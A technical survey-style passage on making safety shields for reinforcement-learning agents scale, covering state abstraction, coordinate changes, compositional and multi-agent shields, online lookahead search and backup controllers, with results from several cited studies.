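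The full model of the classic maze has about $10^{50}$ states. Most of them differ only in which dots are left, and the dots affect the score but not the ghosts. Without the dots, a state consists of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is, and the number of states falls to about $10^{12}$. The reduction is a factor of $10^{38}$, or roughly $2^{126}$, which matches about 126 dots that are each either present or eaten.

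Jansen and colleagues avoided solving the whole model of $10^{12}$ states at once by computing the shield for one decision at a time and looking only 10 steps ahead. For each calculation, the model checker, the program that calculates the risks, needed only the states that Pac-Man and the ghosts could reach within those steps. The researchers also left out ghosts too far away to matter. These smaller models had about a million states each. The largest maze, 27 by 25 cells with four ghosts, took 269,426 calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.

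The model without dots is therefore larger than "billions" suggests, but the model checker handled far less than that at once. The short horizon also affected the results. In a 9 by 7 maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. In the largest maze, the average score rose from −129 to 340, but the win rate was zero with and without the shield. According to Jansen and colleagues, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled by three or four ghosts. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately before combining the results, which can underestimate the danger because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

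Shields that cover an unlimited horizon in a single calculation have been built for much smaller models. The 2025 experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used models with 81 to about 100,000 states.

Leaving out a variable doesn't change the winning region if the variable affects neither which states are unsafe nor how the remaining variables change. Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the goal position as examples for their delivery drone. In the original Pac-Man arcade game, a few larger dots make the ghosts briefly harmless, so whether those dots have been eaten matters for safety. An engineer could still leave this out by assuming that the ghosts are always dangerous. The resulting shield would be safe but would keep Pac-Man away from ghosts he could eat. An optimistic assumption, such as leaving out a drone's cargo and using the braking distance of an empty drone,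 could make the shield unsafe.

### Why a coarse grid can leave nothing safe

Position and speed are continuous, so even a single moving object has infinitely many states. Engineers often divide the state space into a grid of rectangular cells and solve a game in which each cell is one state. The shield permits the same actions everywhere in a cell, so an action must be safe at every point in the cell. The game has a transition from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ if at least one point of $C$ can reach $C'$ under $a$. The environment chooses among these transitions.

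The grid becomes more pessimistic with every step, because the game keeps track only of the cell the system has landed in and lets the next move start from any point in that cell. The environment can therefore combine moves into a path to a crash that no real system could follow.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, show how far this can go. In their example a point $(x,y)$ circles the origin at a constant distance, and there is a round obstacle in the middle. Any point that starts outside the obstacle stays outside it for ever. Every 1.2 seconds the controller observes the new position, approximately

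$$x'=0.36x+0.93y,\qquad y'=-0.93x+0.36y.$$

Sixteen cells of side 1 cover the square from −2 to 2 in both directions. Suppose the obstacle lies within the four middle cells, which are then unsafe from the start. The point (1, 0.1) is in the cell just to the right of them and moves to about (0.45, −0.89). It is still about 1 unit from the centre and has hit nothing, but it is in one of the middle cells, so the algorithm removes the cell it came from. By the same argument, the first pass removes all eight cells that share a side with the middle ones, leaving only the four corners. The point (1, 1) then moves to (1.29, −0.57), in a cell the first pass removed, and the same happens in the other corners. After two passes the winning region is empty, although no point outside the obstacle was ever in danger.

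A finer grid can solve the problem, but halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by four with two variables and by 64 with six.

### Choosing coordinates that fit the motion

Brorholt and colleagues keep the coarse grid and change the coordinates. In the example, they describe each point by its angle and its distance $r$ from the centre. The obstacle becomes a straight band at the bottom of the grid. Since $r$ never changes, no point can move from a safe row into an unsafe one, so the algorithm removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

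The method needs a function $f$ from the original coordinates to the new ones, and its inverse. To find which cells the system can reach from a given cell, the program maps that cell back to the original coordinates, applies the equations of motion there, maps the result forward, and marks every cell the result touches. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is also safe in the original coordinates. They tested the method on three systems.

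| System | Cells, original → new | Synthesis time | Decision-tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s | 4,913 → 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s | 940 → 49 |
| Pole on a cart | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s | 99 → 32 |

The satellite model is the circling-point model with several smaller obstacles, a maximum distance from the centre, and actions for moving inward and outward. The new coordinates are again angle and distance. The gain is moderate because the areas from which a collision is unavoidable form tails behind the obstacles, and following the outlines of these tails requires fairly small cells.

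The ball loses some energy at each bounce, and the agent has to hit it often enough to keep it bouncing. Hitting works only above a height of 4. The new coordinates are the velocity $v$ and the mechanical energy, which is $gp+\tfrac12v^2$ for a ball of mass 1 at height $p$. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so a grid in these coordinates fits the motion well. Pairing energy with height instead of velocity made the algorithm mark every cell unsafe, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

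Brorholt and colleagues knew of no quantity that stays constant for the pole, which the agent balances by pushing the cart left or right. They first left out the cart's position and speed, because neither appears in the equations for the pole. With 30 values per variable, this reduces 810,000 cells to 900. A grid of 20 by 20 cells gave an empty winning region, so they stopped the algorithm after three steps, while the rough outline of the safe region was still visible. They fitted a cubic curve through the middle of that outline and replaced the pole's rotation rate with its distance from the curve, after which 400 cells were enough.

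Brorholt and colleagues claim in their abstract an improvement of several orders of magnitude for the three case studies, but only the bouncing ball improved that much. The number of cells fell by a factor of 800 for the ball, 6.5 for the satellite and just over 2 for the pole. They also chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields looked similar, and neither shield is strictly more permissive than the other.

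The synthesis times also depend on simulating only a sample of points from each cell to find out where the cell can lead. For the ball in its original coordinates, this took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that encloses all possible outcomes. But a sample can miss the worst point of a cell, and the safety proof assumes that the program has found every cell that can come next.

The better-fitting grid also helped the learning agent. On the satellite task, the agent earned an average of 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the new one. The original shield had blocked a wide safe area around the central obstacle.

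A change of coordinates does not change the number of variables, and all three of these shields have only two. The number of cells still multiplies with each added variable, but from a smaller base. A joint model of three bouncing balls would have about $1.4\times10^{17}$ cells in the original coordinates, which is too many to compute, but about $2.7\times10^8$ in the new ones, which is feasible. For a system with many variables, though, someone first has to find coordinates that fit this well.

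### Grids with ranges of probabilities

Like any worst-case game, the game on a grid ignores how likely each outcome is. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which allow for a range of probabilities, are a less pessimistic alternative. The real system may have infinitely many states, while the shield works with a finite number of groups and receives only the group that the current state belongs to. Its risk bound $\beta$ has to satisfy

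$$\beta(s)\ \ge\ \min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\,[\beta(s')]$$

for every group $s$ that isn't already unsafe, where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that may apply when the agent takes action $a$ there.

For a grid, $\mathcal P(s,a)$ can include the probabilities for every point in a cell. If an action leads to a crash with probability 0.02 from one corner and 0.06 from another, the shield uses the risk at the cell's worst point, here 0.06, whereas the worst-case game would forbid the action. The number of cells needed to cover the space is unchanged.

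### The size of the finished table

Once the game is solved, the table of permitted actions has to fit on the machine that uses it, which may be a small processor on a drone. Neighbouring states usually permit the same actions, so it is easy to replace the table with a much smaller decision tree, a series of tests such as "is the distance below 5 metres?"

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for a simulated car that has to keep 20 metres from other vehicles. With three lanes and variable speed, the lookup table had 232,216 entries and the tree had 555 nodes. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the table had 358 entries and the tree had 7 nodes. The trees are small partly because the researchers supplied some tests by hand, such as the distance to the nearest car in a lane, which serve much the same purpose as a good choice of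 coordinates. The trees for the bouncing ball and the other systems from Brorholt and colleagues are similarly compact.

Rieder and colleagues learn trees that reproduce the shield exactly, so the compression doesn't weaken the guarantee. Looking up an action takes longer than reading one table entry, but a tree with 555 nodes has 277 tests, so a lookup never needs more than 277. Unlike a table of risks, the tree is built for a fixed risk threshold and has to be learned again if the threshold changes.

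Compressing the table does not reduce the computation needed for synthesis, because the program has to compute the full table first. This took 50 seconds for the three-lane car.

### The work of writing the model

TempestPy can compute a shield and attach it to standard training software with a few lines of code. Pranger and Könighofer say the remaining requirement is a model of the environment, which they describe as a formidable challenge to build. An engineer has to write the model in the language of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, decide which features to leave out, and supply the function that translates observations into states of the model. If this function rounds a distance up instead of down, the shield uses the permissions for the wrong state. TempestPy can't detect such errors because it has no other description of the environment to compare with the model.

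Pranger and Könighofer remove this work for one family of test environments. Their MiniGridSafe is a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile characters. It generates the PRISM model from the environment, so the two always match. Pranger and Könighofer want to extend the automatic translation to simulators for robots and for groups of agents, where nobody has yet written the rules in a form that is as easy to translate.

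Parts of a model can also come from data. Jansen and colleagues had no description of how the ghosts in Pac-Man move, so they recorded them in small mazes and counted how often a ghost took each turn. To reduce the number of recordings needed, they grouped Pac-Man's positions relative to the ghost into zones, such as near and to the north, and assumed that the ghost behaves the same wherever Pac-Man is within a zone. The counts are averages over each zone, whereas a grid cell takes its value from its worst point, so the shield's risks are estimates that may be too low for some positions.

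## Splitting one large shield into several small ones

Even with decision diagrams and better coordinates, engineers still have to do one computation for the whole system. If they can split the system into parts, the numbers of states add instead of multiplying. Two games that each have five variables with 100 possible values have $2\times10^{10}$ states in total, compared with $10^{20}$ for a single game with all ten variables. Engineers can build one shield for each safety rule, each region of the map, or each machine. But the parts affect one another, so shields that are each correct on their own can fail when used together.

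### One game for each rule

*Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that splits circuits by requirement. The program examines the gates behind the circuit's error output and, where possible, rewrites the error as "error 1 or error 2 or error 3". For each of these errors, it builds a smaller game with only the latches that can influence that error. It solves these games separately and intersects the results.

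The intersection can still contain states from which the agent loses. Suppose a railway crosses the road 2 and 3 cells from the wall, so the vehicle driving toward the wall must also never stand still there. At distance 3 and speed 1, the wall shield permits only braking. Braking would stop the vehicle on the crossing, so the crossing shield permits only holding speed. The state is safe in each game, but the shields have no action in common. This also affects earlier states, such as distance 4 and speed 2. Both shields permit braking there, but braking leads to distance 3 or 2 at speed 1, where they have no common action. The program therefore has to run the elimination algorithm once more on the combined game, starting from the intersection.

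How much splitting saves depends on the circuit. In one set of 75 circuits, the controller multiplies two matrices of zeros and ones, and each entry of the result depends on only one row and one column. The program solved all 75 with splitting and 36 without. On 108 circuits that manage access to a shared data bus, it solved 106 without splitting, while three versions that use splitting solved between 76 and 93. Of 674 circuits in one collection, the program found a way to split 351, and the versions with splitting solved 20 that the version without it could not. Brenguier and colleagues recommend running all versions in parallel.

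### Why a car cannot keep itself safe

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, split the shield by agent. Their main example is a platoon of cars in a single line. The front car drives unpredictably, and each of the others chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once a second. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay between 0 and 200 metres. If two cars collide, they stop and no longer respond to their controllers.

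A local shield for one car covers that car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Only the rearmost car has a shield that can enforce the obvious local rule, which is to keep that gap between 0 and 200 metres. Any other car can be hit from behind, which leaves it stuck and unable to get out of the way if the car ahead reverses. Measuring the gap behind doesn't help, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. A joint shield for the whole platoon avoids the problem because it also controls the car behind.

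The solution is to compute the local shields in order. Nothing can hit car 1 from behind, so its shield can enforce the rule without help, and this guarantees that car 1 never runs into car 2. The engineer can then compute the shield for car 2 in a model that leaves out collisions from behind, and continue in the same way up the line. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*. If $\phi_i$ is the rule that agent $i$'s shield enforces, the engineer has to prove

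$$\langle \phi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\phi_{i-1}\rangle\ \text{agent } i\ \langle\phi_i\rangle\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,$$

which means that agent $i$ keeps its rule as long as agents 1 to $i-1$ keep theirs. Agent 1 assumes nothing, so $\phi_1$ holds. This makes the assumption for agent 2 true, so $\phi_2$ holds, and so on to $\phi_n$. The shields don't need to communicate while the cars drive, because the engineer has already settled which car is responsible for which gap.

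Each shield must also account for what its agent cannot see. Suppose two warehouse robots must not be in a narrow aisle at the same time, and each observes only its own position. If each shield let its robot enter because the other might be outside, both robots could enter. Brorholt and colleagues therefore count an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe.

The order of the agents matters because, when assumptions are circular, valid local proofs may not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Suppose the engineer computes each robot's shield on the assumption that the other robot prevents a meeting in the aisle. Each shield can then let its robot enter at any time and still have a valid local proof, because the assumption already rules out a meeting. But neither shield prevents one, so both assumptions can fail and the robots can meet.

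In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) allow agents to rely on one another in a circle, but check all the promises together. Their algorithm looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of these actions keeps every promise. In the aisle, the promise "robot 2 stays out" lets robot 1 enter whenever it likes, which is useful if robot 1 has the more valuable task. Without any promise, two independent shields would have to keep both robots out. However, the check runs on the shared environment combined with a monitor for every promise, so it again requires a joint model.

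### From 12 hours to 6.5 seconds

Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a joint shield for three cars. They stopped after 12 hours, when the program had done less than 3 percent of the work. At that rate, the full computation would have taken more than two weeks. They then reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres. Computing the joint shield then took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the distributed shield.

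With the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds to synthesise. All the cars follow the same rules, so Brorholt and colleagues reused this shield for the nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten. If one counts speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, the local game has about 50,000 states, the three-car game about 160 million and the ten-car game more than $10^{32}$. A joint shield could permit some actions that the local shields forbid, because it can coordinate the cars.

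The shields also made learning easier. Since they rule out collisions from behind, what a car observes depends only on the cars ahead of it, so Brorholt and colleagues could train the cars one at a time, starting at the front. The aim was to minimise the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. The lowest total was 26,435, which is an average gap of about 29 metres with one measurement a second. Cars that chose at random among the permitted actions had a total of 71,871, an average of about 80 metres. A single learner that controlled all nine cars under the same shields did only slightly better than random.

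For comparison, they trained cars without shields, using MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent algorithm, and a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. They started with a penalty of 100 and doubled it until safety began to get worse, arriving at 1,600. The best of these policies had a cost of 16,854, well below that of the shielded cars, because it drove very close to the car ahead, risking a crash. Other training runs often ended with costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties. The share of safe episodes rose during training, but a significant number were still unsafe.

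The gap between 16,854 and 26,435 doesn't isolate the shield's effect on performance, because the shielded cars used a different learning algorithm and Brorholt and colleagues ran MAPPO with its default settings.

In a second study, the penalty brought no such advantage. Ten production units in a chemical plant pass material to one another and to two consumers. Each unit can open or close its inflows but cannot block its outflows. No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its one external supplier may deliver less than its consumer takes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that no unit run empty, which is stricter than the original rule. Units 1 to 3 can guarantee this without help, units 4 and 5 can guarantee it if units 1 to 3 do, and so on through the plant. The program needed only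 two kinds of shield, one for units with one outflow and one for units with two, and computed them in less than a second. The shielded agents reached a cost of 172 when trained one at a time, compared with 291 for the best agents trained with a penalty, whose penalty was 25,600.

### Splitting a map that the agent cannot fully see

A shield for an agent with incomplete information has to work with sets of possible states, so splitting the map helps more than it would with full information. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a 65-state maze in which a part has 37 states. Splitting the maze lowers the maximum number of sets from about $4\times10^{19}$ to about $10^{11}$ for each part.

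They tested the method on four kinds of grid world. In Obstacle an agent must get past traps, in Refuel a rover must not run out of energy, in Evade the agent must escape a robot, and in Intercept it must catch one. They divided the grids into quarters. For Evade and Intercept, they used one part for each combination of the agent's quarter and the robot's quarter, which makes 16 parts. The first number in brackets below is the width of the grid, and a timeout means the computation was still running after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

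| Task | States, whole | States, part | Time, joint shield | Time, split shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 26 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 50 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | 1,235 | timeout | 860 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade(16,2) | not given | 14,501 | timeout | 9,601 s |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | 10,032 | timeout | 4,601 s |

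Splitting slowed the computation for the smallest maze, probably because setting up four games took longer than solving one tiny one. Larger tasks ran much faster when split, and Refuel(16,18) was at least 116 times faster than with the joint computation.

Carr and colleagues also claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but their state counts don't support this. The largest model for which they computed a joint shield has 10,368 states, and the largest split model with a stated size has 49,235, about five times as many. Evade(16,2) may be larger, but they don't give its full size. If none of its 16 parts has more than 14,501 states, the whole model has at most about 232,000, roughly 22 times as many as the largest model with a joint shield.

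### Hopeless states at a border

The agent can move from one region to another, so each shield must take some account of states outside its own region. Carr and colleagues give each region a border made up of the outside states that the agent could enter in one step. In that region's game, an agent that reaches a border state stays there forever, so the state counts as safe unless it is listed as unsafe. They prove that no run permitted by all the shields visits an unsafe state. Every state the agent might enter next belongs to some region or its border, and that region's shield forbids the action if the state is unsafe.

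But a border state can be safe now and still make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose an engineer divides the road to the wall between distances 3 and 4. If the vehicle holds its speed at distance 5 and speed 2, it reaches distance 3 or 2, still at speed 2. Neither state is a crash, so the shield for the far region permits the move. But both are outside the winning region, so the shield for the near region has no safe action to permit. The theorem still holds, because the permitted run ends there without a crash, but a real vehicle would keep moving. The joint shield would have made it brake at distance 5.

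In the experiments, agents with split shields committed no violations during or after training, while unshielded agents averaged 3,153 and 1,023. The agents in these grid worlds have no momentum, so they may rarely encounter hopeless borders. Split shields made the goal harder to reach during training, when 75 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 90 percent under a joint shield. After training, 95 percent of runs succeeded with either kind of shield.

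An engineer could close the gap in the proof by treating a border state as unsafe whenever the next region's shield cannot keep the agent safe from there. If the agent can cross in both directions, each region's result depends on the other's, so the engineer would have to repeat both computations until neither result changed.

### Shields for several agents

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a different rule at borders. They divide the map into blocks, each with a *factored shield* that monitors whichever agents are inside. An agent can cross a border only if both shields allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. Each shield accounts for the possibility that a departing agent has to stay, so blocking a crossing never causes a collision. This requires an action that is always safe, such as stopping, which a robot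 on a grid has but an aeroplane does not.

On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a joint shield for more than two agents. With factored shields, four agents in a simulated navigation task had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 collisions in an easier layout and 14,419 in a harder one. Waiting at borders somewhat reduced the agents' reward. In two-agent tests, their reward was nearly as high as under a joint shield on three maps, but only about half as high on the fourth. In separate tests without shields, raising the penalty for collisions did not reliably prevent them, and on two maps some agents learned to stop pursuing their targets.

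Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid the waiting by changing which agents share a shield. Each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their actions jointly, and when they separate, it splits again. The program has to compute these shields while the agents move, so it looks only $k$ steps ahead, and it uses a learned model of the environment. Xiao and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only with high probability, and Brorholt and colleagues object that a $k$-step lookahead cannot guarantee safety for ever.

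Some methods need no communication at run time. According to Adalat and colleagues, Melcer and colleagues start from a joint shield and choose one safe joint action for each situation. They then add actions to each agent's permitted set as long as every combination remains safe. This keeps the safety guarantee but rules out actions that are safe only when agents coordinate, and it requires computing the joint shield first.

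*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies agents that see only nearby cells. Each local shield tracks the situations consistent with what its agent has observed so far. In tests with three agents on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, agents that chose actions at random collided in 97 percent of runs without a shield and in none with one. But a permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 41.4 percent of runs when the agents could see one cell in each direction, and in 2.2 percent when they could see two. A more cautious shield never ran out, but it mostly kept the agents where they were, and fewer than 1 percent of runs ended with all agents at their targets.

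| Method | Communication at run time | Guarantee | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | within blocks and at borders | absolute | waiting at borders |
| Dynamic, Xiao and colleagues | between nearby agents | high probability | repeated computation |
| Decentralised, Melcer and colleagues | none | absolute | needs a joint shield first |
| Local, Yang and Yoshida | none | until a shield runs out of actions | frequent failures with short vision |
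| Ordered promises, Brorholt and colleagues | none | absolute | no circular assumptions |
| Joint promises, Adalat and colleagues | none | absolute | check on a joint model |

"Absolute" here means that the guarantee holds as long as the model is correct.

### Strong coupling and handwritten promises

The platoon is an unusually favourable case, because each car interacts only with its neighbours and the line provides a natural order. Cars that meet at a junction have no such order, so an engineer must decide in advance which car gives way, even when another choice would be better. A factored shield must consider all the joint actions of the agents in a block, even if many gather there. Dynamic shields merge into a single joint shield if all the agents come close together, which is when the risk of collision is greatest.

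Someone also has to find a good way to split the system. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises for the platoon and the plant by hand, and call finding them "an art". ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose their blocks by hand. Carr and colleagues did the same with their quarters, but suggest that a program could look for groups of states with few transitions between them. Brenguier and colleagues' program already splits circuits automatically, but only where it can separate the error into several smaller ones.

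Adalat and colleagues automate the search for promises. Their program builds candidates from short temporal-logic formulas and keeps the combinations that pass the joint safety check. During training, a learning algorithm picks the combination that earns the most reward. The agents can reach the best safe policy only if the candidates include promises that allow it. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 candidate promises for each of ten agents, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, so the program can check only a small fraction.

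## Shields that search ahead while the agent runs

Splitting a shield reduces the offline computation, but the program must still cover every state of every part, although an agent visits only a few of them. A shield can instead start from the agent's present state and analyse only what can happen in the next *k* steps. This needs no table of the whole state space, but the shield must finish the computation in the time available at each step.

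Suppose a drone can take four actions at each step, and a second drone, which the shield doesn't control, can respond in four ways. One step then has 16 possible outcomes, and *k* steps have $16^k$.

| Steps ahead | Branches | Time at a billion branches per second | Positions of the two drones, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond | 3,721 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 18 minutes | 48,841 |
| 15 | 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 231,361 |

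The last column is much smaller because many branches lead to the same place. A drone that moves one cell per step can reach at most $2k^2+2k+1$ cells in *k* steps, which is 221 cells for ten steps. A program that reuses its results for positions it has already analysed can therefore skip most of the computation. But each additional drone multiplies the number of positions by up to 221, so with four other drones instead of one, the number could reach about 5 × 10¹¹.

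### Using the time between decisions

Many agents don't have to decide at every step. A service robot in a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the end, and *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposed using this time to compute the shield for the next decision. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a maze to collect apples while avoiding collisions.

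When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program builds a small model of everything that can happen until the next crossing and for a fixed number of moves after it. It weights the possible positions of the other snake by their probability. It then computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each corridor leading away from the crossing, and the shield permits only the safest ones. If the other snake turns before the agent reaches the crossing, the program can update the result.

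With a horizon of 17 moves, every computation took less than a second. With 20 moves, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 moves, the average was over 10 seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. The length of the snakes made little difference.

These maxima come from 200 measured computations, so they are not worst-case execution times. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on the computing time and restrict the method to agents that can wait if the result is late. A robot in a corridor can wait, but a drone in a gust of wind may not be able to.

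Searching ahead while the agent runs saves computation by skipping states the agent never reaches. The largest offline shield for Pac-Man described earlier took about 0.07 seconds per calculation. Each calculation could have run between two decisions, and one game needs only a small fraction of the calculations.

An agent trained with such a shield may also need it afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play aggressively and then let each play 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870 games, compared with 698 for the agent trained with one. Adding a penalty for every blocked action raised the shield-trained agent's wins to 776 at best. When tested with a shield, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games. The agents trained with a shield had encountered too little danger to learn to avoid it, so the shield's run-time computation continues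 after training.

### Running a copy of the game

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) describes a shield that has no model of the game but can run the emulator ahead of the actual game. The shield tries sequences of actions in the emulator and blocks any action that it can't continue safely for a fixed number of steps. The games are deterministic after a randomly chosen start, so the search branches only on the agent's actions. With up to 18 actions at each step, there are up to 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 × 10¹² of ten.

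The shield first simulates what the agent would do without intervention and searches for alternatives only if this leads to a violation, so it rarely has to try them all. As long as the agent behaves safely, the shield adds little computation. However, Giacobbe and Kroening found that the computation grew exponentially with the number of steps.

They wrote 43 safety rules for the games, such as not letting a gun overheat. Trained agents violated 24 of these rules regardless of the learning algorithm used. A shield that searched five steps ahead was enough for all the rules that an agent can satisfy by reacting within the last ten frames. But one of the two agents they tested with the shield broke 26 of the 43 rules in every test run, with or without it. In the bowling game, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. By the time the miss is within five steps,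 no action can prevent it, so the shield lets the agent carry on as before.

### How far ahead is far enough

The same thing can happen in the vehicle-and-wall game. At distance 5 and speed 2, a one-step search lets the vehicle hold its speed, although the full shield makes it brake there. A two-step search blocks this. On this small map, a two-step search permits the same actions as the full shield if the vehicle starts in the winning region.

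In a finite safety game, a long enough search always gives the same permissions as the winning region. If the elimination algorithm removes its last state in pass $N$, a search of $N+1$ steps is enough. But finding $N$ generally requires solving the game, which the search was meant to avoid. Engineers can sometimes use a physical limit instead, such as the longest time a vehicle needs to stop.

### A backup controller that is safe for ever

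A short search can guarantee safety forever if it ends in a state from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, this controller can brake and stay stopped, and for an aircraft it might circle at a safe height. Könighofer and colleagues describe one such method, model predictive shielding, which they credit to Li and colleagues. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller. It accepts the action only if the backup always reaches such a state without a safety violation. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

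The guarantee follows by induction. The agent starts in a state from which the backup is safe. The shield accepts an action only if the backup is also safe from every state the action can lead to. If the shield rejects the action, the backup is still safe from the current state. The agent therefore always has at least one safe way to continue, however short the search.

This also reduces the computation the search needs. The shield checks one proposed action and one fixed controller, so the search branches only on the environment's responses. With four possible responses per step, ten steps produce about a million branches instead of about 10¹². If the environment is predictable, the shield simulates only one path.

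The shield permits only actions from which this particular backup can recover. Braking is safe from every winning state of the vehicle game, so a shield with a braking backup rejects no safe actions there. But if the vehicle could avoid an obstacle only by steering, that shield would reject safe manoeuvres. Predictive safety filters reject fewer safe actions because they plan a new backup trajectory at every step.

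*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) combines a one-step search with backup controllers for systems with more than 800 variables. A grid with ten values per variable would have 10⁸⁰⁰ cells. The method avoids a grid by handling only linear dynamics, in which a matrix multiplication gives the effect of each step. Offline, it generates many simple linear controllers and looks for a schedule for switching between them that keeps the system safe. While the agent runs, the shield computes the range of states that the agent's next action could lead to, and intervenes if that range leaves the region in which the schedule is verified.

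This guarantee is weaker than the one for a vehicle at rest, because it holds only with high probability and for a chosen number of steps. For nonlinear systems, engineers would have to approximate the dynamics and treat the error as noise. More noise makes the verified region harder to establish.

### Searching in a learned model

A robot in an unfamiliar place has no emulator it can run ahead. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduced *latent shielding*, which searches in a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The network works with a compressed description of each situation instead of full images. According to *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this takes little enough computation to search 15 steps ahead.

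Sampling avoids the growth in branches. About 265 random futures are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence, however many branches there are. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 26,500. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) gives probabilistic bounds for a shield that uses a learned model.

But these bounds don't cover everything that can go wrong, because small prediction errors add up. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, it predicts a whole sequence of 15 steps correctly only about 74 percent of the time. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds *safety critics*, networks that estimate the danger remaining at the end of each simulated path. In the paper's example, a robot steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. A two-step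 search doesn't reach the vat, but a critic may have learned that the belt is dangerous.

The Atari version also learns its backup, a policy trained to keep expected violations low. Nobody has proved this policy safe, so the induction argument above doesn't apply. The guarantee of latent shielding holds only within the learned model, so the agent's actual safety depends on how accurate that model is.

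A learned model that lists its states can support a much longer horizon. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a horizon of 100 steps by default and recomputes the shield every 1,000 training episodes. Dynamic programming makes such a long horizon possible because the computation grows only linearly with the number of steps, but it has to process every state in the model.

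### Asking a logic solver

With continuous variables, even a one-step search covers infinitely many actions. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) describes the safe actions with formulas instead of listing them. Its main example is a robot that measures distances to obstacles with 23 laser beams. If a beam detects an obstacle in the robot's path, one rule requires the robot's next forward move to be shorter than the distance to that obstacle. The robot has no momentum in this model, so looking one move ahead is enough.

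If the agent's action satisfies all the rules, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for the closest action that satisfies them. If the optimiser runs out of time, the shield uses any safe action found by a logic solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

This works only if a safe action always exists. Before the robot runs, Kim and colleagues therefore check that

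$$\forall o\ \forall h\ \exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h),$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $h$ is the shield's record of past moves, $a$ is the action and $\varphi$ stands for all the rules together. Logicians call such a set of rules *realizable*.

The check matters because sensible rules can conflict. Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place, to stop the robot from going in circles. When the shield stored 100 moves and distinguished only three kinds of action, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With 30 kinds of action, the robot never ran out in 500 episodes, but the offline check showed that it still could run out.

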